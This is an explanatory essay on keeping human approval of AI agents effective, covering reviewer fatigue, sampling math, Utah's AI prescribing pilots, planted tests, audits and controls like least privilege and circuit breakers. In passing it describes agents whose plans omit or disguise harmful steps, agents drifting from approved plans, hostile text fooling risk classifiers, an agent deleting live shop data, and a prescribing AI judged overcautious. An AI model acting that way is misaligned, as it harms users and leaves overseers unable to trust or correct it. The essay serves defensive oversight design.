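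The order of requests also matters, because in this model a request can weaken only the reviews that come after it. If reviewers could take the riskiest requests first, adding low-risk ones at the end wouldn't weaken the riskier reviews. This usually isn't possible with a coding agent, because its requests arrive in the order of the work. But finished code and samples of past decisions can wait, so reviewers can start with the riskiest before they tire.

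### How much of this is simulated

Turan's study had no human participants. Its formula assumes that reviewers tire, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Language models playing three kinds of reviewer labelled the actions, and they agreed only moderately about which were risky. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one called 45 safe, so the number of dangerous actions is debatable.

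Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which fits the general shape of the curve. But even early on they refused only about 17%, whereas Turan's fresh reviewer catches every harmful action. If every reliability in the small case were 17% of its stated value, 40 requests would still be the best of the four options. But the reviewer would stop only 1.3 harmful actions instead of 7.5, so sending the right number of requests helps little when the reviewer can't recognise the harm.

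### Five places to ask

Reviewing a plan lets a person make one decision instead of dozens, before the agent has done any work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but nobody seems to have measured how many harmful plans people stop. The main weakness is that a plan may leave out the harmful step or make it sound harmless, as with the shop's "reset test data". The agent can also depart from the plan later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against its raw action logs. Software could also compare the agent's commands with the approved plan and ask for approval again when they differ.

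Harm is easiest to see when a person is asked for approval just before an irreversible action. Yan's experiment gives some support for asking at that point, since most participants refused an unrequested public post. AWS suggests letting agents read freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody answers in time, the action should normally stay blocked.

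The hard part is recognising which actions are irreversible. AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final classification, because hostile text could cause a model to misclassify a dangerous action as low-risk. But fixed rules can miss a deletion hidden inside an ordinary-looking script.

A person can also approve new permissions, for example by deciding once whether an agent may access a database instead of reviewing every query. This works if the permission is narrow. AWS says people should periodically reconfirm riskier standing approvals and never approve a whole type of operation without limits. Many Claude Code users allow any Python command, which suggests that people grant much more than a task needs and then forget about it.

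Spending and volume limits let a person approve an amount of risk without judging each action. An agent that may spend $100 before asking can't waste $10,000, and Meta's daily caps on automatic code changes work similarly. There is little direct evidence on how much harm such caps prevent. They fail when a single permitted action is disastrous, or when the limit applies to each agent separately, so that 31 agents with $100 limits can spend $3,100 together.

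Checking a random sample afterward can't prevent the harm in the sampled cases, but it can reveal a recurring fault before it affects many more people. If a share *p* of cases is faulty, the number of cases needed for a probability *P* of finding at least one fault is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up. When 5% of cases are faulty, a 90% chance of finding one takes 45 cases, the same number that Bodkin and colleagues give for audits. When 1% are faulty, it takes 230. A reviewer who recognises only half of the faults needs about twice as many cases, and a sample will usually miss a rare disaster altogether.

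### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the possible harm at every stage.

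This was one of three pilots Utah added that month. The other two are for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change, so Nolla can't loosen the safety protocol by itself. It also forbids the company to disclaim legal liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement lasts twelve months and states that it isn't an endorsement.

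Under draft legislation that Utah published in November, only Nolla's first stage would involve meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that this review would require a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Nolla's second stage seems to fit a separate category in the draft, for systems that act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the result.

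### What results would justify each step?

Reaching the 100th patient isn't itself a reason to stop approving prescriptions in advance. Suppose the physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 100. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because

$$(1-0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

If the physicians recognise only half the harmful prescriptions, the limit rises to about 6%. A 3% limit might be acceptable for mild creams whose side effects patients notice and can stop, but it would be much too high for a drug that can kill. The state should therefore know how severe the possible errors are, and how many the physicians would have caught, before it moves to later review.

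If none of 500 patients receives a harmful prescription, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harmful prescriptions falls to 0.6%. But some side effects take weeks to appear, so the state needs time to follow up with the last of those patients before counting them as successes. Rare groups also need separate attention, because if one patient in 50 has a condition that changes which treatment is safe, the first 100 patients will include only about two with that condition.

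The weekly sample then has to be large enough to reveal whether the system is getting worse. If 5% of prescriptions become harmful, a physician who checks 20 a week and recognizes every harmful one has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks. If only 1% become harmful, it takes 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance. A new model version or a longer list of drugs would be a good reason to return to advance approval, since the earlier results came from a different system.

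Early results can be hard to interpret, as an older Utah pilot shows. In that pilot, a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Physicians were to review its decisions in real time for the first 250 patients, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information about a case, a second reviewed it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

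The 97% figure is reassuring, but it comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. A renewal counted as appropriate if either physician approved it, and apparently nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had accepted. Both physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might both have missed the problem. The state has started an independent review.

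Physicians thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it didn't recommend renewal, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would help patients who need their medication, but it could let more unsafe renewals through. The company would therefore need to recheck the system's error rate after the adjustment and before reducing review. It plans to check 10% of cases in the next phase.

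Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April the board sent a letter asking the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Involving doctors from outside the company before a pilot starts would make it easier to agree on which results should move the pilot to the next stage or back to the previous one.

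### Keeping reviewers able to judge

Even a well-placed approval request achieves little if the reviewer has stopped thinking about their answers. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for designers of AI agents and the organisations that use them, including having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. If a Utah physician chose an acne treatment before seeing the AI's choice, agreement between the physician and the AI would be much more informative. This takes nearly as long as doing the work unaided, so it suits a sample of cases better than every case.

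Another idea is to ask the reviewer a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption their approval depends on. An agent can also finish a sensible unit of work and present related changes together, so the reviewer can judge their combined effect.

Organisations can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval. The shop's developer wants the tax bug fixed, so a colleague might be a better judge of a risky deletion. That colleague also needs time to review it and a manager who doesn't reward them for approving quickly.

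Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might then leave requests open longer just to look careful. Most of these proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how much each would help people who oversee AI agents.

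### Planted test requests

Planting harmful requests among real ones directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. In the shop, the software could occasionally show a reviewer a prompt to delete the live database and record the answer, without running the command even if the reviewer approved it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

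A few tests give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 test cases has a measured catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Pooling results across a team narrows the range and makes it harder to single out individuals. The organisation also has to track how many harmless requests the team refuses.

The tests work only if they resemble the harms that matter. If every planted request is an obvious deletion, reviewers may learn to spot those and still miss a subtle leak of customer data. Knowing about the tests may also make reviewers more alert, which helps as long as the tests continue.

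### Audits of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people at companies that use AI to develop AI still understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The meeting would resemble an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants could use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions.

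The team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one person can explain it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. If the team fails, anything that depends on the work would not be released until the team fixed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the team could lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues don't want any individual punished, partly so that engineers don't take the blame for systems they couldn't control.

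If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, or up to 135 hours of meetings plus preparation. In that case, auditors would do better to look for warning signs, such as large changes with almost no human comments.

No AI company has piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might help. But someone who understands the code may still approve a harmful change, especially with a deadline approaching. The audits would complement planted tests, which measure what people refuse.

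### Controls that need no attention at the time

Some controls work even when nobody is watching. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, such as a password for the shop's test database alone, and revoking that access afterward. Someone still has to predict what the task requires. If they make the permissions too tight, users may get tired of granting exceptions and allow everything.

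Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a mistake, though this doesn't help with leaked data. The shop's database could mark deleted orders as hidden and erase them only after 30 days. A monthly check would then be early enough to restore them, provided the agent can't shorten the waiting period or erase the backups.

A *circuit breaker* stops a process automatically when something unusual happens. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of stock markets, which adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when prices fell suddenly, possibly in part because of automated trading. The shop could pause any program that deletes more than 20 orders in an hour. That would have limited the damage from the agent's command, but not from the cleanup job that deleted a single real order.

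A circuit breaker also leaves a person to decide whether to resume the process, as OpenAI's staff had to before restarting their hacking tests in July. Ideally, that person knows why the breaker tripped and has the authority to keep the process stopped.

### Will competition remove the gates?

One objection is that every approval gate slows work down, so a company that keeps its gates will lose to one that drops them. Developers have already switched off many of their own permission prompts, and Doctronic's interest in approving more renewals shows a similar pressure in medicine. People may abandon even a good check if it slows them down.

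Better placement can save time as well as prevent harm. In the small case above, a reviewer who sees 40 requests stops more harmful actions than one who sees all 100. Least privilege and reversible deletion can remove more requests from the queue. However, this reasoning applies only to approval steps that were preventing little harm. Requiring advance approval for every prescription may prevent real harm and still take a lot of time.

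For those gates, Narayanan and Kapoor point to regulation, such as US supervision of medical devices, which they say often enforces caution where mistakes have serious consequences. Like liability, a rule that binds every competitor removes much of the advantage of skipping a check. They also acknowledge credible concerns that rules for high-risk AI could become too burdensome, which is another reason to require approval only where it changes decisions.

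Bodkin and colleagues argue similarly for outside mandates, and add that AI companies have their own reasons to keep track of what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work.

These replies are strongest in fields like medicine, where a regulator can refuse permission to loosen a check. Nobody has that power over an online shop's coding agent. The controls most likely to stay in place there are those that take developers little time, such as a password that opens only the test database.
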